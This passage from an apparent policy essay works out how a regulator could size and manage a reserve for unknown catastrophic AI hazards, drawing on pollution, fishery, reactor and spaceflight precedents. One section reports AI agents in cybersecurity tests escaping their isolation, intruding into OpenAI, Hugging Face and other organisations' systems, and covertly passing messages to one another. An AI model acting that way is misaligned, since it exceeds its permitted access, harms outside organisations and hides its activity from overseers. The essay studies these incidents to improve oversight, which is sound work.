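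The cases also differ in how officials learn that a reserve is too small. An inspector can sample a lake every month, and a fishery council gets a new stock assessment every few years, so a small reserve can work if someone uses the results to correct the plan. A reactor with too little margin looks like a safe one until it has an accident. Developers can count small AI incidents, much as fishery managers count landings, but they can't track catastrophes that way. The reactor and the shuttle are therefore better guides than the lake for a limit on catastrophic risk.

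### A target of 1 in 10,000 a year

Suppose a government decides that all advanced AI systems together may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. It first has to define a catastrophe. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the definition the company uses to comply with regulations. It covers "foreseeable and material risks" of large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The government could use the 50-death threshold but not the word "foreseeable", which would exclude unknown hazards from the total.

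The table divides this target using several of the precedents. The fourth column assumes that the government splits what is left equally among the three threat models in Anthropic's August risk report: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

| Precedent | Risk multiplier | Left for all known threat models, per year | Left for each of three | Reserve share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
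| Customary 10% for lakes | 1.1 | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| Shuttle before Challenger | 5 | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 80% |
| Early Soyuz rockets and reactors | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 90% |
| 1982 shuttle estimate, smallest error | 80 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 2.4 million | 98.8% |
| 1982 shuttle estimate, largest error | 800 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 24 million | 99.9% |

The target is only an illustration, and the reserve shares would be the same for any other target. The choice of precedent matters a lot, since the allowance for known threat models is 720 times as large in the top row as in the bottom row.

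The convention of reserving 10% is the weakest precedent for AI. That reserve is too small for the ordinary errors of lake models, and states can at least sample the water and revise their plans. With a 10% reserve, the true risk from AI would exceed the target if it were just 12% above the calculated risk.

Multipliers of 5 and 10 come from technologies that resemble advanced AI in being new, complex and built in a hurry. Large space programmes have exceeded their cost estimates by similar factors, and their costs are easier to check than their risks. Benjamin and colleagues report that, after adjusting for inflation, Apollo cost about 3 times its first estimate, the Hubble telescope 3.3 times and the shuttle 4.6 times. They chose these programmes as examples of large overruns, so the figures don't show how large overruns usually are.

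The multipliers also apply only on top of a full-scope assessment of the known risk, which no AI developer has published. Anthropic focused its February 2026 risk report on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Its assessments also rely heavily on judgment. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic explains that the model gets top marks on many of the company's most objective tests, which leaves it with noisy trends and the impressions of staff who use the model.

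This is closer in method to the 1982 shuttle estimate, which rested on engineering judgment. But using that estimate's error, a factor of 80 to 800, as the multiplier for AI would be a mistake, because the estimate made a year later was too low by a factor of only three. The two estimates mainly show that the size of the error is unpredictable without a thorough assessment.

The fairest comparison may be the Titan IV rocket, which failed between 8 and 20 times as often as predicted. Its assessment left out design and manufacturing errors, and an AI assessment that covers only three threat models has a similar gap. On this thin evidence, a multiplier of 10 is a reasonable minimum for now, which leaves 1 in 100,000 for the known threat models. A regulator could lower the multiplier to 5 once developers had completed a full-scope assessment, which would double their allowance and give them a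 reason to do the assessment.

The regulator would have to apply the multiplier to an estimate that had not already been raised for caution. Anthropic's August rating of misalignment risk already includes such an increase, so multiplying a figure based on it by 10 would count the same doubt twice.

A fuller assessment need not be expensive. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year, officials describe an attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Losses exceeded $240 billion in an earlier scenario about an attack on nuclear power plants. The whole insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

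Such an exercise would fill only part of the gap in an AI risk budget. Insurers estimate how much damage a scenario would do, but not how likely it is. Their estimates would help decide whether a scenario counts as a catastrophe. The list would also grow slowly, at one scenario a year. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI catastrophes may be much larger than most terrorist attacks and may trigger one another, so the exercise might have to expand a great deal.

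### Why a more capable model might need a larger reserve

So far, the multiplier is the same for a modest update as for a model that far exceeds its predecessors. The shuttle and rocket guidelines suggest that it should differ. Their multiplier rises from 2 for familiar technology to 3 for new technology built under time pressure, and to 5 if safety also loses its priority. Applied to the AI target, these multipliers would leave 5, 3.3 and 2 in 100,000 for the known threat models. A large jump in an AI model's abilities fits the guidelines' broad definition of new technology fairly well.

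However, novelty is only one reason the multiplier rises. In their conclusions, Benjamin and colleagues single out pressure to meet overly optimistic schedules and budgets. They cite a method for estimating human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely. They also argue that proven technology reduces the missing risk only where a programme handles the other factors badly. A regulator who looked only at capability would therefore treat rushed and unhurried releases the same.

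A jump can also make a model harder to assess. When Anthropic combined hundreds of tests into one score, most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was highly uncertain. The company concluded that the model could not automate AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. This is a reason for a larger allowance for error in the known risks, much as the Pacific council's scientists assign more uncertainty to fish they have studied less.

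An AI developer also loses experience when it replaces a model. The total risk of new rockets halved about every 40 flights, but a developer may replace its model long before it has learned that much about it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released its successor, Mythos 5, nine weeks later.

Suppose that a model's known threat models account for a risk of 2 in 100,000 and that its missing risk is 8 in 100,000, so the total just meets the target. Suppose also that a week of closely watched use teaches the developer as much as one flight taught rocket engineers, so the missing risk halves every 40 weeks. After 80 weeks with the same model, the missing risk would be down to 2 in 100,000, and a reserve share of 50% would be enough. The table shows the levels at which the missing risk settles after many releases if the developer instead releases a new model every nine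 weeks and each release brings back some of the missing risk that the developer had removed.

| Part of the removed risk that returns with each release | Missing risk just after a release, per 100,000 | Just before the next release | Reserve share needed after a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 6.8 | 80% |
| Half | 7.0 | 6.0 | 78% |
| A tenth | 3.5 | 3.0 | 63% |

With frequent releases, even a half restart is almost as bad as a full one, because the developer never has time to build up much experience between them. A full restart is probably too pessimistic for Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) calls it a new large language model, but its scores on cyber tests were only modestly higher than Mythos Preview's. Some of what Anthropic had learned presumably still applied, just as the Delta rocket benefited from Thor's failures.

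The result depends heavily on the assumption that a week of use is as informative as one flight. Millions of people can use an AI model in a day, and if the developer learned as much from a day of use as from a flight, the missing risk would fall from 8 to 2.7 within nine weeks. But engineers may learn little from a system that rarely fails, as the early shuttle flights showed. The example is stronger evidence that fast replacement slows learning than it is for any particular reserve.

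### The jump to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test of whether a regulator could measure a capability jump well enough to base a reserve on it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes how Anthropic judged the model's hacking skills dangerous enough to limit access to a few major technology companies.

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

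Others described the same jump differently. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend if one allowed for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to build larger models. Anthropic found that its own models had recently improved at between 1.86 and 4.3 times their earlier pace, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period.

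Suppose a regulator starts with a multiplier of 5 and doubles it for a model that is a full year ahead of the trend, in proportion:

k = 5 × (1 + months ahead ÷ 12)

Seven months gives a multiplier of 7.9, which leaves about 1.3 in 100,000 for the known threat models. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, this allowance would be 1.6 or 1.0 in 100,000. If the regulator multiplied 5 by Anthropic's ratio instead, the allowance would be 1.1 or 0.5 in 100,000. The measurements alone could therefore change the allowance by a factor of about three. Both formulas are also invented, and no accident record shows how the missing risk grows with a model's distance from a trend.

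The index also measures a hazard already on the list, since a model that is better at exploiting software flaws increases the calculated risk from cyberattacks. That risk belongs in the cyberattack allocation, which may have to grow while others shrink. A jump in scores on known tests is a reason to enlarge the reserve only to the extent that untested abilities rise too. This seems likely when a model improves broadly, but test scores can't confirm it.

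Reports from companies that used Mythos Preview don't settle whether capability jumps should raise the reserve. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws, but the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. It therefore made a known hazard worse without revealing an unknown one, though this is only one company's experience with one kind of hazard.

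### Split releases and unreleased models

Tying the reserve to capability jumps would give developers a reason to avoid appearing to make one. An early version of Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, which put it roughly three months ahead of the trend. If Anthropic had released that version first, and the regulator had then redrawn the trend through it, the April version would have looked about four months ahead instead of seven, and its allowance would have been 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 1.3.

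A regulator can prevent this by fixing the trend in advance. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for automated research, which requires progress at double the normal rate. The company compares progress with two baselines, the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to its research. Several small releases can't raise the second baseline if AI helped to build them. But a fixed trend eventually goes out of date, and somebody has to decide when to replace it.

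Jumps can also happen in models that are never released. Axios reported that Anthropic does not plan to release the internal model it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A reserve based on the general index would barely change, even though Model 2 had improved considerably at the work that most concerns people worried about automated AI research.

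The regulator would have to define when a model counts as new. Anthropic's policy covers internal models as well as public releases, and requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company was late, because its launch partners seem to have had access well before 7 April.

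### How many people use the model

A model's capability may matter less than how much people use it. Suppose people have a billion conversations with an older model, at a missing risk of 1 unit per million conversations, and 10 million with a newer one, at 10 units per million. The older model contributes 1,000 units and the newer one 100, even though each conversation with the newer one is ten times as dangerous. Doubling the use of the older model would therefore add ten times as much risk as doubling the use of the newer one.

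The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which happened between December 2025 and August 2026, all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are less capable than the company's Mythos class. This fits the view that widely available models do more harm in practice, but we would also expect it if restricting access to Mythos worked.

It is often hard to separate what a model can do from how much people use it. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious software flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview had just come out, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and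 raised four false alarms.

### Three rules for setting the reserve

A regulator could keep the reserve share fixed, tie it to how far a model is above the trend, or lower it as monitored use of the model accumulates. The table applies each rule to Mythos Preview, as if it were the only model in use. The trend rule uses the formula above and Epoch AI's central estimate. The monitored-use rule starts with a multiplier of 10 and assumes that the missing risk halves every 40 weeks.

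| Left for known threat models, per 100,000 a year | At release | After 9 weeks | After 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 80% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share tied to distance above trend | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Share that falls with monitored use | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The fixed share is the easiest to check and the hardest to manipulate. It is also the least informative, because it is the same for a well-studied model as for one that nobody understands yet. It would suit a regulator that has few technical staff or expects to argue with developers over every measurement.

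The trend rule responds to a jump, but it later relaxes even if nobody has learned anything about the model. After seven months, the trend catches up with Mythos Preview and the allowance returns to 2.0. The regulator could avoid this by keeping the distance measured at release, but would then need another basis for relaxing the rule.

Monitored use provides that reason. It also rewards developers for watching their models, which is useful even if the reserve is the wrong size. But it is hard to decide what counts as monitored. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and a simple count of conversations would include them. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress noted that the earliest of the incidents in Anthropic's cyber tests happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed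 for about three months. Under this rule, 12 weeks of apparently uneventful use would have raised the allowance by about 20% while the company had evidence of a real incident in its files.

Use should therefore count only if someone has examined the records closely enough to find such incidents, and perhaps only after an outsider has checked a sample. The regulator also has to allow for growth in use. If the missing risk per conversation halves while the number of conversations doubles, the total missing risk is unchanged and the reserve should stay the same.

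The best choice is probably to lower the reserve as monitored use accumulates, and to use a capability jump only to decide whether a new model inherits its predecessor's record. This would require judging whether a model is significantly more capable, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not estimating how many months ahead it is. A modest update could keep most of its predecessor's reduction in the reserve, while a model like Mythos Preview would start again with a multiplier of 10.

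The regulator would not have to raise the reserve for every older model at the same time. If each model i has a calculated risk Cᵢ and its own multiplier kᵢ, the requirement is

k₁C₁ + k₂C₂ + … ≤ T

Suppose the older models together have a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 and, after long monitoring, a multiplier of 3. They use 3 of the 10 units in the target, which leaves 7 for the new model. The new model has a multiplier of 10, so its calculated risk can be at most 0.7 in 100,000. If its calculated risk is 1.4 in 100,000, the developer can add safeguards or halve the number of people who have access. Restricting access also reduces the risk from dangers nobody has listed, which a filter for one kind of dangerous request may not do.

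## When a new AI hazard is found: draw on the reserve or cut existing shares

A regulator that holds a reserve for unknown AI hazards needs a rule for what to do when someone finds one. Suppose the regulator sets a total risk target of 100 units, allots 16 to each of five known threat models, and holds the other 20 in reserve. (A risk multiplier of 10 would require a reserve of 90, but 20 keeps the arithmetic simple.) Researchers then discover a sixth hazard, which would take up 12 units with developers' current safeguards.

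The regulator can take the 12 units from the reserve or from the five existing shares. It can also raise the total, or stop the activity that creates the hazard until developers have reduced it.

| Response | Total | Each of the five threat models | New hazard | Reserve | Largest multiplier the budget can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on the reserve | 100 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 1.09 |
| Cut the shares equally | 100 | 13.6 | 12 | 20 | 1.25 |
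| Raise the total | 112 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 1.22 |
| Stop the activity | 100 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 1.25 |

Raising the total is the hardest response to defend. The target is the amount of harm society will accept, and finding another source of harm is no reason to accept more. A regulator that raised the total for five such hazards in a row would end up with a total of 160. New evidence about the benefits of AI might justify a higher target, but it would count equally whether or not anyone had found a new hazard.

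### What a discovery implies about the rest of the list

One reason to draw on the reserve is that it was set aside for hazards like this one. The 12 units of risk existed before anyone noticed them, and the discovery only moved them from the unknown part of the budget to the known part. If the regulator still holds 20 units for the unknown, it may be counting the same risk twice. But the list of known hazards lacked a serious one, so it may lack others, which is a reason to refill the reserve.

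Both arguments are sound, and how much weight each deserves depends on how sure the regulator was about the number of missing hazards. Suppose every missing hazard carries 12 units of risk and has the same small chance of being found in a given year. The regulator thinks there is a two-thirds chance that one hazard is missing and a one-third chance that three are. The expected missing risk is 20 units, which matches the reserve. A discovery is three times as likely if three hazards are missing, so it raises the probability of that case from 33% to 60%. In that case, two hazards with a combined risk of 24 units are still missing, so the expected missing risk is now 60% of 24, or 14.4 units. Taking all 12 units for the new hazard from the reserve would leave 8, which is too little, but the regulator no longer needs the full 20.

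In general, if the regulator expected m missing hazards, with a variance of v, the expected number after one discovery is

m − 1 + v/m

The −1 accounts for the hazard that has joined the list, and v/m adjusts for what the regulator learns about the others from the discovery. This adjustment is larger the more uncertain the regulator was.

| What the regulator believed before the discovery | Expected missing risk before | Expected missing risk after |
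|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 units are missing | 20 | 8 |
| One hazard is missing (two-thirds chance) or three (one-third) | 20 | 14.4 |
| The number missing follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events | 20 | 20 |
| None is missing (two-thirds chance) or five (one-third) | 20 | 48 |

A regulator who thought the list was probably complete, as in the last row, should more than double the reserve after one new hazard is found. Nobody has good grounds for saying how many AI hazards are missing from the list, so the lower rows probably describe AI better than the first.

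A new hazard also suggests more missing risk if someone stumbles on it than if a thorough search finds it. Suppose a search had an even chance of finding each missing hazard and found only this one. In the second row, the expected missing risk would then fall to about 6.5 units, less than the 8 that remain after drawing on the reserve.

### Who pays and who reports

Drawing on the reserve costs developers nothing at first, so they have little reason to hide a new hazard, but it leaves the public with less protection against the next one. Developers can also free ride on a shared reserve. Suppose four developers of equal size share the reserve and will later split the cost of refilling it equally, at $2 million per unit. One of them creates the new hazard and could reduce it from 12 units to 4 for $10 million. That would save the group $16 million but the developer itself only $4 million,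 so it leaves the hazard as it is. If it had to refill the reserve alone, it would spend the $10 million.

Equal cuts impose stricter limits on developers for a hazard they may have had no part in. Each of the five threat models loses 15% of its share, whether the extra safeguards this requires are cheap or nearly impossible. A developer also gains little by reporting its own hazard, since the report tightens every developer's limits, including its own. It does have a reason to look for safeguards that would cost less than the cuts.

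Stopping the activity puts the cost on the responsible developer, which gives it the strongest reason to fix the problem but also the strongest reason to keep quiet about it. If a pause would cost $50 million, and a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being exposed at a total cost of $200 million, the expected cost of silence is only $20 million. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to raise the chance of exposure above 25% or the cost of exposure above $500 million.

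### What happens in rivers, fisheries and aircraft

Under EPA's *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs* (2012), a draft memo without legal force, changing the margin of safety in a pollution budget for a river or lake is a revision that generally needs EPA's approval. A state that uses its reserve capacity for a new or growing source only has to update its records, and EPA recommends 30 days' notice. This rightly protects the margin for ignorance better than the room for growth. But a footnote suggests that reserve capacity may be especially relevant for pollutants with unknown sources, such as PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. A new factory could then use room kept for undiscovered sources without EPA's approval.

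If a new source appears and the state has no reserve, the memo allows the state to cut other shares. It may also cut the shares of sewage works and factories when monitoring shows that farms and other diffuse sources have missed their targets. Sources with enforceable permits then have to make up for those without them. The state can also raise the total if it adopts a less strict water quality standard and EPA approves it.

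EPA advises states to write the conditions for later adjustments into the original budget, or to get alternative sets of allocations approved in advance. An AI regulator could usefully do the same, because developers will argue less about a rule before they know who will lose under it. Revising budgets later takes staff time away from other work. EPA has since counted more than 73,000 TMDLs and points out that writing new ones, or carrying out existing ones, may do more for water quality than revising old ones.

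Fishery managers distinguish between a fleet that exceeds its limit and a limit that was set wrongly. If boats with a limit of 9,000 tonnes land 9,500, an accountability measure may reduce the next year's limit to 8,500. Where fleets have separate limits, managers can deduct the overrun from the limit of the fleet that caused it. Federal guidelines normally call for deducting the full overrun when a stock is depleted and supposed to be recovering. They also advise a council to re-examine its whole system of limits if a stock's catch exceeds its limit more than once in four years, so repeated overruns count as evidence that the system may be at fault as well as the fleet.

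A new stock assessment, by contrast, can leave all the fleets with less to divide. If it lowers the overfishing limit from 10,000 tonnes to 7,000, the Pacific council's formula lowers the acceptable catch from 9,560 tonnes to about 6,690. The council keeps its buffer at 4.4% rather than using it up to protect the fleets' existing shares.

Aviation regulators have no numerical reserve to draw on, so they require a fix. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same type. The directive is legally binding and may require an inspection, a new part or a limit on how pilots fly the aircraft, usually by a deadline. Airlines generally pay, although the manufacturer sometimes covers the cost. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of establishing that they have occurred, which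 gives them less opportunity to weigh the cost of reporting.

Most directives let aircraft keep flying until the deadline, so passengers bear some extra risk for a limited time. When that risk is too high or the remedy doesn't work, the FAA can ground the aircraft. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months.

A directive with a deadline suggests that the regulator could make better use of the AI reserve by lending from it. The 12 units are a yearly rate, so a hazard that developers eliminate in two months uses only 2 units of that year's risk. The regulator could lend the units to a developer that reports a hazard promptly, set a deadline for reducing the hazard, and stop the activity if the developer misses it. A developer that hides a hazard would get no loan and would have to stop at once.

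The regulator would also have to re-estimate the missing risk. If the new estimate is 14.4 units, as in the second row of the table of beliefs, the reserve has to rise by 6.4 units, from 8 to 14.4. The developers responsible for the new hazard could free those units by reducing it from 12 units to 5.6. If they can't, the five older shares would each have to fall from 16 units to about 14.7.

### Agents that got out of their test environments

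In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate tasks had also found ways to leave each other messages and share what they learned.

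OpenAI had listed cyberattacks as a hazard since 2023 and had isolated the models to prevent this kind of access, so the escape was mainly an underappreciated hazard. Collaboration between agents that were supposed to work alone is closer to an unknown hazard.

One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant. They fixed the faults they knew about and tests resumed. By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A regulator told about the outage at the time would probably have treated it as a software fault and assigned it almost no risk. This is a reason to start with a large allocation for a poorly understood hazard and reduce it once investigators know more.

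OpenAI connected the events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but some other research was slowly resuming under stricter controls. The company accepted significant costs and delays by choosing to stop this work. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

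The disclosure led to further discoveries. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. On 29 July, Irregular, the outside company involved in Anthropic's tests, told OpenAI about another incident in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet.

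These later incidents had a different cause. OpenAI's models had exploited unknown software flaws to reach Hugging Face, whereas the tests run with Irregular had an internet connection left open by mistake. If a regulator had taken 12 units from the reserve on 21 July to cover the first cause, 8 would have remained. If the second cause had also needed 12, the reserve would have been 4 short about a week later. But the later reports are weaker evidence than the first that many hazards are missing, because by then people were searching for this kind of incident. Anthropic's six runs were also only about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed.

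Both companies published their findings, but full reporting is harder to secure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May, which matter for judging whether the company could have stopped earlier.

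European regulators responded more slowly. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reaches. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

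Such fines could discourage other developers from searching their records, which is the only reason Anthropic's incidents came to light. But without any penalty, developers would have less reason to contain their tests properly. The Commission could preserve both incentives by penalising poor containment and late reporting, while reducing the fine for companies that search their records and disclose promptly.

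### Weaknesses in cryptography

Stopping a model is much less useful when the hazard exists whether or not anyone runs the model. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explains that researchers testing unreleased models at each company discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so they existed long before any AI model found them. If the companies had switched off their models, another laboratory could still have found the flaws.

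Milder warnings had come earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but both would have appeared in a count of discoveries that included harmless ones.

The companies reported the later weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The permanent fix is to replace the vulnerable cryptography with post-quantum standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

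On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same change. In a statement with two other agencies, the NSA judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for rapid upgrades. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call.

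The authorities accepted the new risk temporarily while pressing for its removal. In a risk budget, this resembles borrowing from a reserve, though no one had set one aside. Much of the cost falls on the owners of computer systems, who did not make the discovery. The NSA warns that some may have to replace hardware because its cryptography is difficult to update.

If the hazard needed 12 units and owners had removed half of the exposure by mid-2027, the regulator could return up to 6 units to the reserve. It could not count on getting all 12 back, even after every system had been upgraded. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and an upgrade does not protect messages they have already copied. The regulator would therefore have to allocate some of the 12 units permanently. Only people with access to the restricted findings could estimate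 how many, so an AI regulator without that access would have to rely on the companies and the security agencies for the figure.

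## Whether any number for unknown AI hazards can be justified

If an official sets a total risk target for AI and divides all of it among the known threat models, the reserve for unknown hazards is zero. A careful official might do this without meaning to, by declining to give a figure for the reserve because the evidence is so thin. Nobody has evidence that the risk from unknown hazards is small enough to justify a reserve of zero, and the records of reactors and the shuttle suggest that it isn't.

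This argument for a number applies only when a total is being divided, so it does not apply to developers that rely on capability thresholds. An official who has set a total could still ask for an adequate margin without specifying its size, as NASA's safety panel did when it called for a healthy margin. But then neither the developer nor an inspector could show whether the developer had kept the margin.

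### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analysis that leaves something out can still produce a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they mean one in a billion if their argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

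P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, and the second is the same calculation for a flawed argument. Suppose the one-in-a-billion argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 1,000. The second product is one in a million, which makes the disaster about 1,000 times as likely as the experts calculated.

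An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Castle Bravo is more like a missing threat model than Kelvin's estimate is, because the one reaction left out supplied most of the energy.

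Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the chance that the machine would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider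 had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to law. It quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge can learn almost nothing about the danger from a figure that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is much higher.

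Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. But they argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their correction therefore matters for a limit of 1 in 10,000 but hardly at all for an estimate of 10%.

Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. One reply is that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply is less useful for AI because people have described several mechanisms by which it could cause a catastrophe. Someone could still argue that AI might prevent catastrophes nobody has foreseen. That is a reason to accept a higher total risk target, but it doesn't change how much of the target the unknown hazards use up.

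### When the unknown part exceeds the target

A list of AI threat models is also an argument that the listed dangers make up nearly all the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the list is badly incomplete and, in that case, a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which uses up the entire target from the earlier reserve calculation and leaves nothing for the known threat models.

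The first 1% looks optimistic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviewed published overviews of such risks and found their coverage "fairly subjective". Chin's own list of six risks includes cyberattacks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, none of them among the three threat models in Anthropic's August report. The second 1% is harder to judge because it concerns harm by a route that nobody has described.

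The table shows how much of a target of 1 in 10,000 the unknown part would use up under other assumptions.

| Chance that the list is badly incomplete | 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it is | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of the target | all of it | 10 times the target |
| 10% | all of it | 10 times | 100 times |
| 50% | 5 times | 50 times | 500 times |

The share given by the risk multiplier, 1 − 1/k, is always below 100%. Using the multiplier means assuming that the missing risk shrinks as developers reduce the known risk. In the flawed-argument formula, the second product stays the same however much developers reduce the listed hazards. A developer in the middle of the top row could eliminate every hazard on its list and still only just meet the target.

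Dividing the target differently doesn't help in such a case. If the regulator believes its own figures, it can refuse permission, or raise the target and tell the public how much risk it is accepting. It can also require developers to reduce one of the two factors. For example, limiting who can use a model might lower the yearly chance that an unlisted hazard causes a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. Unknown hazards would then take up 20% of the target, leaving 80% for the known threat models.

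A second list can reduce the other factor. Ord and colleagues observe that a new argument shrinks the unknown part if it is independent of the first. If two teams each had a 1% chance of missing something important, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both missed it would be 1 in 10,000, and the unknown part would fall to 1% of the target. But people who write lists of AI risks read one another's work. If the second team missed half of what the first had missed, the unknown part would still be 50% of the target. They therefore also recommend setting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that tries to assess it objectively.

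The regulator might be tempted to solve the problem by changing a 1% to 0.1%, and no evidence would clearly prove the lower figure wrong. But to do the calculation, someone has to write down the 0.1% and defend it.

Even a regulator who doubts the whole approach should hold back some reserve. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that this reasoning about flawed arguments is right, and a 90% chance that the missing risk is zero, it should still hold back a tenth of what the formula requires. In the example with two chances of 1%, that is 10% of the target.

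### Numbers that people have given

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that an unforeseen human-caused danger will lead to existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other way. His total for all causes is 1 in 6, so unforeseen dangers make up about a fifth of it, the same share as the reserve at the chemical plant.

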